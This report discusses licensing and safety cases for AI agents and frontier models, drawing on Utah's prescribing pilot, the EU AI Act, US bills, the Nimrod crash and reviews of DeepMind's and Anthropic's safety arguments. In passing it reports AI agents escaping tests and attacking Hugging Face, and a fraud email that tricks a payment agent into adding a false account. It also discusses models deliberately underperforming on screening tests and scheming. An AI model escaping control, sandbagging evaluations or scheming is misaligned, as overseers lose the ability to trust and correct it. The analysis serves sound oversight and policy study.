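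The authority can attach conditions to the licence, such as a spending limit or a duty to report every mistaken cancellation. It can make the licence expire after a year, so that the company has to produce new evidence, and it can require a new decision if the company changes the model or gives the agent new tools. The authority also needs the power to suspend the licence quickly. But hospitals that rely on the agent could run short of supplies if it stopped overnight, so the company should have to keep enough human buyers to take over.

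### Licensing a company, a model or a use

A legislature can license the company that develops or runs an agent, the model inside it, or a particular use.

| What needs the licence | Older example | What the authority examines | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | A bank | Staff, security, monitoring and finances | A flaw in one product |
| The model | A new medicine | Abilities, tendencies and safeguards | Dangers that depend on where people use it |
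| The use | A driverless taxi service in one city | The whole system in its setting | Unapproved uses, and the model's other abilities |

Only a licence for the specific use would have been likely to uncover the ward with its own stock system. But an authority that licensed every business use of a general-purpose agent would have to review hundreds of thousands of applications. Licensing a few companies or models is much less work, but the authority then has to judge a product that people may use for almost anything.

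Registration and self-certification resemble licences but are weaker. Registration gives the authority a record of who is carrying on an activity, and the authority normally has to accept any complete form. Under self-certification, a company declares that its product meets the legal requirements and faces penalties if the declaration is false. California has passed one law on certifying independent AI evaluators and another on registering AI auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Customers should be able to treat a certificate as evidence that an evaluator has met a standard, but registration may confirm little more than an auditor's existence.

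### Utah's staged approval for AI prescribing

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health writes new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes an approval with most of the parts of a licence for a particular use. Utah had already let another company's system renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. Starting with renewals is cautious because a doctor has already examined the patient and chosen the drug.

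Nolla's system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. This condition limits the harm each mistake can cause, however often the system makes one. For example, it rules out isotretinoin, which patients swallow to treat severe acne and which can cause serious birth defects.

Supervision loosens as the system treats more people. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, the physician reviews each decision after the system has made it, and for later patients checks only a weekly sample. The physician can stop a bad prescription before it reaches a pharmacy in the first stage, but by the time of the review in the second stage, the patient may already have started using the cream.

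By the rule of three, if the physician finds no mistakes in the first 100 cases, the state can be 95 per cent confident that the system's error rate is below 3 per cent. After 500 cases without a mistake, that limit falls to 0.6 per cent. A mistake that affects 1 patient in 1,000 would still have a 61 per cent chance of not appearing in those 500 cases. These thresholds may be acceptable for acne cream but would be far too low for insulin or blood thinners.

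How well the weekly sample works depends on its size. Suppose an update introduces a fault that affects 5 per cent of prescriptions, and the physician checks 20 a week. The checks have a 64 per cent chance of including at least one faulty prescription in the first week and an 87 per cent chance by the end of the second. These figures assume the physician recognises every error and doesn't approve whatever the system suggests.

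The reported thresholds are based on the number of patients. A stronger licence would also specify how many errors would keep the system in its current stage or send it back to the previous one, so that it couldn't advance just by serving enough patients.

### Conformity assessment in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a "high-risk" system, usually the company that developed it, to complete a conformity assessment before selling the system or putting it into service. In most of these assessments, the provider certifies its own system.

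The EU's AI Act lists sensitive uses that count as high-risk, including hiring, exam marking, credit scoring and some police work. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can assess the software itself, without an outside body. It checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documents with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the software as the documents describe. It then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the software in an EU database. Regulators can demand the documents later and can fine the company for a breach, up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

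The rule is stricter for biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. The provider may assess its own system only if it has fully applied the official technical standards. Otherwise it generally needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national government has approved to carry out such assessments. AI in products that already have safety laws, such as medical devices, goes through the usual procedure for that product, which often involves a notified body. TÜV Rheinland was acting as a notified body when it approved PIP's quality system for breast implants. Certificates last for four or five years at most, and a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

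The duties for the listed uses were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. The duties for AI inside regulated products will apply from August 2028. Europe therefore has almost no experience yet of how well self-assessment works for AI.

Under New York City's hiring law, employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, and few published an audit. The AI Act could fail in the same way, since a provider can conclude that a system for a listed use isn't high-risk if, for instance, it performs only a narrow procedural task. The purchasing agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk in the first place, because the list doesn't include buying hospital supplies.

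Frontier models come under separate rules. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching, or becoming certain to reach, 10²⁵ training operations. It must also assess and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't need the Commission's approval to release the model. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

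### American proposals for frontier models

The US government does not require approval for frontier models either. An executive order from June 2026 invites developers to submit them for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. Even without a licensing law, the government issued an export control directive on 12 June that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide.

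In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that this directive is a good reason to create a proper approval process. The directive followed another company's report of a way around the model's safeguards, not a systematic comparison with rival models. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had made the model safe. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and four colleagues made a similar complaint about opaque standards in a letter described in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2026). Under an approval law, developers would at least know in advance what they had to show.

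The oldest proposal still before the Senate is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in 2025. It would create a Department of Energy programme to test models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the tests would estimate the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control, attacks on critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior".

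According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, nobody could deploy such a model unless its developer complied with the programme's participation rules. Violations would cost $1 million a day, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The developer would have to take part, but the summary doesn't mention a standard that the model must meet, as a licence would require. The fine may also be too small to matter much by itself, because a company that earned $30 million a day from a model would lose only about 3 per cent of it. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the two senators were pressing for a vote.

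Warner's proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would have required developers to give the government access to a model 45 days before release. On 29 September 2026 he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and the Republican Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

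Another of Warner's bills, the Secure AI Development Act, would require developers to give a model's weights to the National Security Agency at least 21 days before release. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* lists fines of at least $100,000 a day for companies that fail to comply. King & Spalding point out that developers would not need the government's approval or have to fix anything the agency found. The bill would therefore give the agency no power to delay a release, even if it found a serious danger.

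Cruz has been negotiating a different bill with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), this bill would go further than Warner's. Developers would have a duty to design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the senators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions.

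A power to block differs from a licence because the model goes on sale unless the government acts, even if officials are only busy or undecided. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the Senate negotiators had published no text by mid-September and that their talks had stalled by the end of the month. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released her own principles, which include federal safety standards and continuous testing by the government and outside groups. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that her staff had not yet decided how to enforce them.

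The main proposal in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would register developers and license the private organisations that check them, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Trahan's office. The models themselves would not need a licence. A checker that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it, and the commerce secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. Sexton objects that the bill never requires anyone to decide before release whether a model is safe enough for the public.

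*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a separate House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against dangerous models and would require developers to keep the ability to shut them down. The stricter proposals may be the hardest to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills on frontier AI had failed, while modest ones similar to what companies already did had passed.

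### Unlawful until justified

Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale (2024) make the broadest scholarly case for requiring prior approval in *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*. They propose "unlawfulness by default" for high-risk systems. Before using one, a developer would have to show that it was not discriminatory, manipulative, unfair or inaccurate, and that it had a legitimate legal basis and purpose.

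Malgieri and Pasquale would make a company justify its system once, before the system makes any decisions about people. They prefer this to a right to an explanation after a decision. A bank may be able to explain exactly why its software refused someone a loan, and the reason may still be a bad one. The applicant would then have to notice the problem, find a lawyer and challenge a company that knows much more about the software.

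Their argument is persuasive where a system makes decisions about people who have little chance to object. It works less well for the purchasing agent, which could pass all these tests except perhaps the one for accuracy and still cut off a hospital's supplies. A licence for agents would also have to cover the actions they can take and how someone could stop them.

Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues (2024) doubt that governments are ready to license AI. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, they examine disclosure, registration, licensing and audits, and warn that a rule can fail to address the harm that prompted it or can put public goals in conflict. A licensing authority needs agreed standards, reliable ways to measure compliance and expert staff, all of which are scarce for AI.

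Writing the standard reveals the conflict between goals. To prove that hiring software treats racial groups equally, a company usually needs to know applicants' race, but privacy rules may discourage it from collecting that information. Malgieri and Pasquale's authority would have to decide which goal mattered more before it could approve anything.

Guha and colleagues' criticism applies most strongly to licences that require a general finding that a model is "safe" or "fair". Utah avoided much of the problem by approving one task with a short list of drugs, since any dermatologist can judge whether a cream suits a patient. Frontier models are much harder to assess because no profession has long experience of judging whether an AI system could escape human control.

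### What medical device clearance shows

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been approving AI products for years, mostly software that helps doctors read scans. Nearly all of these products have come through 510(k) clearance, in which a manufacturer shows, often without a clinical trial, that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The existing device may itself have gained clearance by comparison with an older one, so a chain of comparisons can lead back to a product that contained no AI.

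*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, by Branden Lee and colleagues (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2025), examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were concentrated among devices without reported clinical validation, meaning tests on patients or patient data.

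These results suggest that the FDA's checks missed problems that ordinary use soon exposed. But the 43 per cent figure probably exaggerates how early the problems appear, because many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall. A recall also doesn't mean that a device injured anyone, since the manufacturer may only have to correct its software.

Only 6 per cent of the devices were recalled, but the study can't show whether clearance made patients safer overall, because nobody knows how many bad devices the FDA turned away or manufacturers never submitted. Still, the FDA could have asked for more evidence from patients before clearing some of these devices. A licence provides little protection if an applicant can get one by showing that its product resembles something the authority approved years ago. An AI authority that cleared each new model because it resembled the last one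 would repeat that mistake, and would be most likely to miss the new abilities that made the model dangerous.

The FDA has a better solution for products that keep changing. It lets a manufacturer get advance approval for a plan that sets out particular updates and the tests each must pass. The purchasing agent's developer could similarly get permission to improve how the agent reads stock records, but would still need new approval before giving the agent a payment account.

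### Capable models below the threshold

Many proposals decide which models to cover by counting training operations. For a standard language model, the number is roughly

6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to adjust the model afterwards. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁵ operations and escapes a threshold of 10²⁶. With 17 trillion tokens it takes 1.02 × 10²⁶ and needs a licence, although the two models would be almost equally capable.

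Developers also need less computation over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the amount needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today could be matched in two years by one that needs an eighth as many and falls below the threshold.

Supporters usually reply that a threshold only has to identify the models that deserve a closer look. A developer can count operations before training starts, when nobody can yet measure the model's abilities. An authority could run cheap screening tests on every model above 10²⁵ operations and reserve a full review for those with dangerous abilities. Sexton would likewise define frontier models by both training and capability. This would catch more models, but some would cheat or deliberately underperform in the screening tests.

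### Weights that nobody can take back

An authority can order a developer to switch off a model that runs on the developer's own computers. Once the developer has published the model's weights, thousands of people may have copies, and suspending the licence won't remove those copies.

Model weights are difficult to recall once released. This is a reason to examine a model more carefully beforehand, although supporters of open models could conclude that it makes licensing futile. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill counts an open-source release as deployment, so developers of open models would also have to take part in the tests. An authority could also require developers to offer a model through their own service for a period before releasing its weights. If each month of use had a 20 per cent chance of exposing a serious flaw, six months would have about a 74 per cent chance of exposing it.

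The delay would slow researchers who need the weights, including those who study safety. An American licence also couldn't stop a foreign developer from publishing a model that Americans then download. Licensing the use would still help in that case, because a hospital supplier would need permission to run the purchasing agent whichever country its model came from, although criminals wouldn't apply for a licence.

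### Costs that fall on smaller rivals

Licensing can protect established companies even if officials treat every applicant fairly. If an application costs $5 million, it takes 1 per cent of a year's revenue from a company that earns $500 million and half from one that earns $10 million. The protection grows if existing models can stay on sale while a newcomer's model waits for approval.

According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act defines a "large" developer as one that has $50 million in revenue and has spent $1 billion on AI development over three years. Only developers of at least that size would need to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. Exempting smaller developers is risky because a small company can build a dangerous model cheaply by modifying someone else's.

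Large companies' products aren't necessarily safe either. In a study by Branden Lee and colleagues, publicly traded companies made about half of the AI medical devices but accounted for more than 90 per cent of the recalls. This may be because their devices were more widely used. Even so, an authority shouldn't treat a large compliance department as evidence that a product works, and it should make established companies renew their licences on the same terms as newcomers.

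### The price of waiting

Sexton accepts that government approval could be slow, because frontier models appear every few months and the FDA can take years. Delay also deprives users of the new model's benefits. Suppose a new model is worth $10 million a day more to its users than the old one. A 45-day wait would cost them $450 million. If the review cuts the chance of a $100 billion disaster by half a percentage point, it prevents $500 million of expected harm, slightly more than the wait costs. If it cuts the chance by only a tenth of a point, it prevents $100 million, which is less than the $210 million cost of even a 21-day wait.

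The speed of a review depends partly on money. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, has a budget of $15 million, which Sexton wants Congress to raise to at least $100 million. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If each released four models a year, the present budget would provide at most $750,000 for each review, and a $100 million budget would provide at most $5 million. Both amounts are tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so a shortage of experts would probably delay reviews more than a shortage of money.

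A compulsory wait can also help developers that want to be careful. Lau and colleagues mention a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed warnings about weak oversight of testing to keep releases on schedule. After several AI companies publicly backed a slowdown in September 2026, subscribers sued them, alleging that coordinating the slowdown broke competition law. A statutory waiting period would apply to every company, so none would lose customers by waiting and they would not have to agree to wait.

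Approval also gives politicians a way to punish companies they dislike, as Sexton fears after the Fable 5 directive. Time limits, written reasons and access to a court would reduce this danger. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes letting the government act in an emergency that existing standards do not cover, with prompt review by a judge.

### Models that never reach the public

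A licence that applied only on release would not have covered the research prototype involved in the attack on Hugging Face. According to LegisLetter, the Hawley and Blumenthal bill defines deployment as releasing, selling or providing access to a model, which probably excludes internal tests. Warner's 21 days are also counted back from the date a model enters commerce.

A release licence could even increase the risk. If approval took six months, a developer would have good reason to use its best model internally in the meantime to write software and help train the next model. The public would use an older, approved model while the most capable one ran inside the company with fewer safeguards.

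Several proposals would cover the development or internal use of models. ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to Senate leaders in September 2026 to ask for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. Sexton notes that the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could apply during development. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an earlier House draft would have required developers to include decisions about internal use in their published safety frameworks.

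An earlier trigger for approving a model is hard to choose. Before training, nobody knows what the model will be able to do. During training, the developer may produce a new version every few hours, and an authority couldn't approve each one. Requiring approval only when staff start to use the model would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which happened during a test. Requiring approval before testing would be circular, because the authority needs test results to decide.

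Licensing the company avoids this circularity. An American laboratory that wants to keep anthrax bacteria must first register with a federal programme, whose officials check its security, its procedures and the people who will have access. This registration works as a licence because officials can refuse it, and they can decide without knowing how each experiment will turn out.

A frontier developer could likewise need a licence to test agents for dangerous abilities. Inspectors would check that the test environment was properly isolated and that someone was monitoring the agents and could stop them. They would have to make unannounced visits and read internal logs, since outsiders can't see when a test begins. The licence could also require the developer to report any escape within a day and stop testing until it had found the cause. Under that condition, OpenAI would have had to stop testing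 after the escapes its staff noticed in late May, well before the attack on Hugging Face.

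## Safety cases

With a safety case, a company has to work out for itself how its AI agent could do harm and persuade the licensing authority that it has dealt with each danger. It can't excuse a gap in its argument by pointing out that no rule mentioned the problem. If the authority instead wrote a list of tests and approved any company whose agent passed them, the authority would have to think of every danger in advance. An official who had never visited the dialysis ward would be unlikely to put its separate stock system on the list.

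Safety cases give the job of showing that a system is safe to the people who know it best. Those people also most want it approved, and this conflict of interest has caused trouble in industries that have used safety cases.

### From evidence to a claim

Lee and colleagues divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the agent rarely pays the wrong amount". Evidence is something people can check, such as a record of 3,000 test payments without a mistake. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. In this example, it would have to explain why next year's invoices will resemble those in the test.

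People who write safety cases easily leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim, because it seems obvious to them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises an early safety case template for frontier AI that attached evidence directly to the claim that a model posed no risk of a novel cyberattack.

A case also needs a context, which states the system, use and setting that the claims cover. A defeater is a reason the argument might fail, such as a supplier changing the layout of its invoices. The author should search for defeaters and either remove each one or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

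### A safety case for an agent that pays invoices

Suppose a building company wants an agent to pay its suppliers. The company receives 20,000 invoices a year, averaging $800 each. The top claim of its safety case is that mistaken and fraudulent payments by the agent will cost no more than $50,000 in the first year.

The company has to justify that figure, for example by showing that its clerks used to lose about $50,000 a year in the same ways. This kind of argument is common for AI systems, but Lee and colleagues point out that many of the people and older systems used for comparison never received formal certification.

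The context is one version of the model, one bank account and invoices of up to $5,000. An employee pays anything larger. The company then splits the top claim into four.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: the agent can read every type of invoice the company receives | Tests on all 140 layouts that suppliers use | A supplier adopts a new layout |
| Permissions: the agent can pay at most $5,000 per invoice, and only to accounts on an approved list | The bank's settings, and 50 forbidden payments that the bank blocked | Someone adds a false account to the list |
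| Error rate: the agent pays fewer than 1 invoice in 1,000 wrongly | A trial on 3,000 past invoices without a mistake | Future invoices differ from past ones |
| Monitoring: the company recovers at least half of any money the agent pays wrongly | A bookkeeper found 36 of 40 planted mistakes, and suppliers have returned 70 per cent of past overpayments | The money went to someone who won't return it |

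The trial supports the claimed error rate with 95 per cent confidence, by the rule of three. At that rate the agent would make about 20 mistakes a year. Even if each one cost the full $5,000, the total would be $100,000, and the company would recover half. The agent could make more than 20 mistakes in an unlucky year, but most invoices are far below $5,000, so the real loss should be much smaller than the limit.

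The weakest step is the claim about permissions. Suppose a fraudster emails the company, pretends to be its cement supplier and gives new bank details. The agent handles messages from suppliers, so it updates the approved list. The company pays for cement four times a week, at $4,000 a time, so it loses $16,000 a week to the fraudster and passes its limit in the fourth week, possibly before the real supplier complains.

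The bookkeeper would not notice, because the payments match both the invoices and the list. The 40 planted mistakes were wrong amounts and duplicate payments, so that test did not cover this kind of fraud, and the 3,000 past invoices contained none of it. A fraudster also won't return the money, as honest suppliers do when they are overpaid. One email therefore undermines the claims about permissions, error rate and monitoring.

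The company can fix this by removing the agent's permission to edit the list and requiring an employee to phone the supplier, on a number the company already has, before changing any account. The company then adds a fifth claim to the safety case, that nobody can change an account without this call. The evidence for this claim is the system's settings and a record of recent calls.

Finding that flaw is more useful to the company than the finished document. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worked through a fictional robotics company's decision to let an AI agent write code for its products. Having to explain why they believed the safety argument similarly led them to change both the argument and the system.

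### Combining uncertain claims

All five claims now have to be true for the argument to work. Suppose the company is 95 per cent sure of each, and that they are independent. Its confidence that all five are true is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

or 77 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of all five, the company would have to be about 99 per cent sure of each. A case with 20 independent claims at 95 per cent would give only 36 per cent, so a long and detailed case can be weaker than a short one.

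The chance that losses stay below $50,000 is at least 77 per cent, provided that the five claims together imply the top claim. It could be higher because losses may stay below the limit even if one claim is false, for example if the agent misreads a new layout but overpays by only $300.

Claims are rarely independent, but this has a limited effect here. The company's confidence that all five are true falls to 75 per cent if no two ever fail together, and rises to at most 95 per cent if they tend to fail together.

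Dependence matters much more when a case relies on backups, where only one safeguard has to work. Suppose the bookkeeper misses 10 per cent of bad payments and the bank's fraud filter also misses 10 per cent. If their mistakes are independent, only 1 per cent of bad payments get past both, but if they miss the same payments, 10 per cent do. Both might well miss the payments for cement, since these look like payments the company has made for years.

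### Piper Alpha and offshore safety cases

Feakins and colleagues trace the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Safety cases became much better known after an oil platform disaster.

On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea started a pump without knowing that an earlier shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping into the pipelines they shared with Piper Alpha, feeding the fire, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that the operator of every offshore installation be required to submit a safety case. The UK followed his recommendation in 1992 with the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations.

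An operator has to identify the hazards that could cause a major accident and show how it controls them. It can't run the installation until the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, accepts the case. If the regulator rejects the case, the operator has to improve the installation or the argument and resubmit it.

British safety law generally requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". A company may stop only when further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. This is stricter than Judge Hand's formula. In the purchasing example, rechecking every order would have cost $60,000 a year to prevent at most $20,000 of expected loss, so under Hand's formula the company could skip the rechecks without being careless. Under the British test, the company might still have to do them, because a regulator might not consider a cost of three times the benefit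 grossly disproportionate.

Reported leaks of oil and gas on British installations have fallen since the 1990s, and British waters have had no other disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha. It is unclear how much safety cases contributed. In the same period the industry gained a new regulator and fitted better shut-off valves, and production later declined. All the installations came under the new rules at about the same time, leaving none for comparison. Disasters of this size were also rare before 1992, so their absence since then is weak evidence that safety cases work. In 2011 Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, complained that most papers on the subject gave personal opinions or explained how to write a safety case, without examining whether safety cases worked.

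### The Nimrod crash

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. Leaking fuel had reached a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not get to and that had no automatic fire suppression. All 14 people on board died.

The Nimrod had a safety case, completed only the year before. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew it up, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The official review, quoted in the London Review of Books, found that the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

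Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led that review, later described the case in a speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). He said the case had not properly dealt with 40 per cent of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrods took no part in writing the case, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation.

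The Haddon-Cave review, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, explained that those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence of safety than it looked because the aircraft were getting older, the air force was using them more heavily, and crews in the 1970s and 1980s had grown used to fuel leaks that should have caused concern.

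Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety". He found that military safety cases in general were long and obscure, gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and often came from consultants who might never have seen the aircraft. Auditors mostly checked the process of writing a case rather than its content. Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints in his inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash. One witness told him that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

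Haddon-Cave still regarded safety cases as invaluable. He wanted them to be short, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. He also proposed calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety, but Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected the idea. His advice to write the case in-house is sound for a military aircraft, but a frontier developer's staff may have shares in the company and a release date to meet. They should still write the case, because they know the model, but someone else should look for flaws in it.

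### Arguing for the answer you want

Leveson's main criticism of safety cases is that they encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons to think so, even with the best intentions. Leveson would have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

The building company could do this by offering an employee a bonus for finding a way to steal $50,000 through the agent. That employee would probably think of the false bank details within a day, whereas one told to confirm that the bank blocks forbidden payments might never think of them.

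Supporters of safety cases can answer that a good author already does this by looking for defeaters, which are reasons the case's argument might fail. But a list of defeaters protects people only if someone can refuse approval while a serious one remains on it. The Nimrod safety case left open the risk that later proved fatal, and officials signed it anyway.

### Safety cases for frontier models

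In a 2024 paper, Joshua Clymer and colleagues applied safety cases to frontier AI and described four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside safeguards would stop it, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, or that a trustworthy AI adviser has judged it safe. The UK AI Security Institute began a research programme on safety cases the same year. Its researchers wrote a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities, in which the developer divides the claim into smaller ones and supports each with test results.

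An argument from inability is the simplest of the four, but it fails once the model gains the ability. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a developer could hardly make that argument about its strongest models.

Feakins and colleagues think this early work used the term "safety case" without following enough of the method. In older industries, engineers begin the case when they begin the design and keep it up to date until the system is retired. Frontier developers tend to write theirs when the model is finished, and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and firing birds into it is only one of many checks.

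Lee and colleagues note that developers discover many of a model's abilities after training, whereas engineers specify what an engine will do before they build it. They therefore expect AI safety cases to depend more on how a system behaves and less on how its makers designed it. They reviewed 112 studies to build reusable templates, including one for systems that keep changing, and tried their approach on an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts.

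Both are partly right. No design document would have predicted every ability of a frontier model, so its safety case has to rely more on testing than an engine's does. But if training reinforced a dangerous habit, such as the probing by OpenAI's agents, a developer that kept its safety case up to date during development would have to record the habit as a defeater and address it. A developer that started the case at release could miss the habit, and would never write a case for a research prototype it did not plan to release.

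Feakins and colleagues also ask what counts as a hazard. Clymer and colleagues were concerned with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage, and a safety case limited to harms on that scale would leave out the cancelled dialysis order. A model with slightly wrong goals might do small harms every day and a large one only rarely. An author who considers only catastrophes may ignore the small harms that would have given warning of the large one.

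### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case concerns "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Google DeepMind argues that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation. It then uses test results to argue that Gemini lacks at least one of these.

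*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on the case. Following Leveson's advice, they set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy.

They had trouble with the top claim before they reached any evidence. DeepMind's case did not define "severe harm", so they defined it themselves as more than $1 billion of losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. The case covered "internal deployment" but did not specify whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

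The reviewers then disputed the assumption that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither failure required anyone to hide anything. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, but the damage from the CrowdStrike update easily exceeds it. The CrowdStrike case alone shows that ordinary oversight of staff does not always prevent severe harm.

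They judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini was not highly stealthy on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack that ability in real use. They did not quantify this support because the numbers would have been subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

The overlap matters because DeepMind needed only one of the two abilities to be missing. If it were 80 per cent sure that Gemini lacked the necessary stealth, and equally sure that it lacked awareness, it could be 96 per cent sure that at least one was missing, provided the two claims were independent. But a model that deliberately failed one set of tests might also fail the other. If the two claims were always true or false together, DeepMind could be only 80 per cent sure. The reviewers found no proof that Gemini had not failed tests deliberately.

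They also pointed out that the case depends on a model lacking some abilities that developers deliberately improve, such as awareness of its situation, which makes a product more useful. The case should therefore have specified what behaviour would make it invalid.

DeepMind deserves credit for publishing an argument clear enough to criticize, and the reviewers present its shortcomings as typical of the field. They could not tell whether DeepMind used the safety case to decide on deployment or wrote it only as research. Their criticism came long after the model's release and had no formal effect on it.

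### Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers the company's activities as a whole, including models it uses only internally. Anthropic plans a new edition every three to six months. It rated the risk of a catastrophe through sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible", and gave the same rating to the risk of its models helping with known chemical or biological weapons. It rated the risk for new kinds of these weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty, and the risk from models that automate scientific research as "very low".

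Anthropic is concerned that a model able to do researchers' jobs could speed up the development of dangerous technology, including AI itself. It claimed that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was not close to fully automating this work, and that this was enough to make the risk very low.

Its tests no longer gave much support to that claim. Opus 4.6 had scored close to the maximum on most of one set of research tasks. On another set it scored 0.613, slightly too high for Anthropic to rule out that it matched an entry-level researcher, which required a score below 0.6. So Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The survey asked whether three months of improvements to the software around the model would more likely than not enable it to replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought so.

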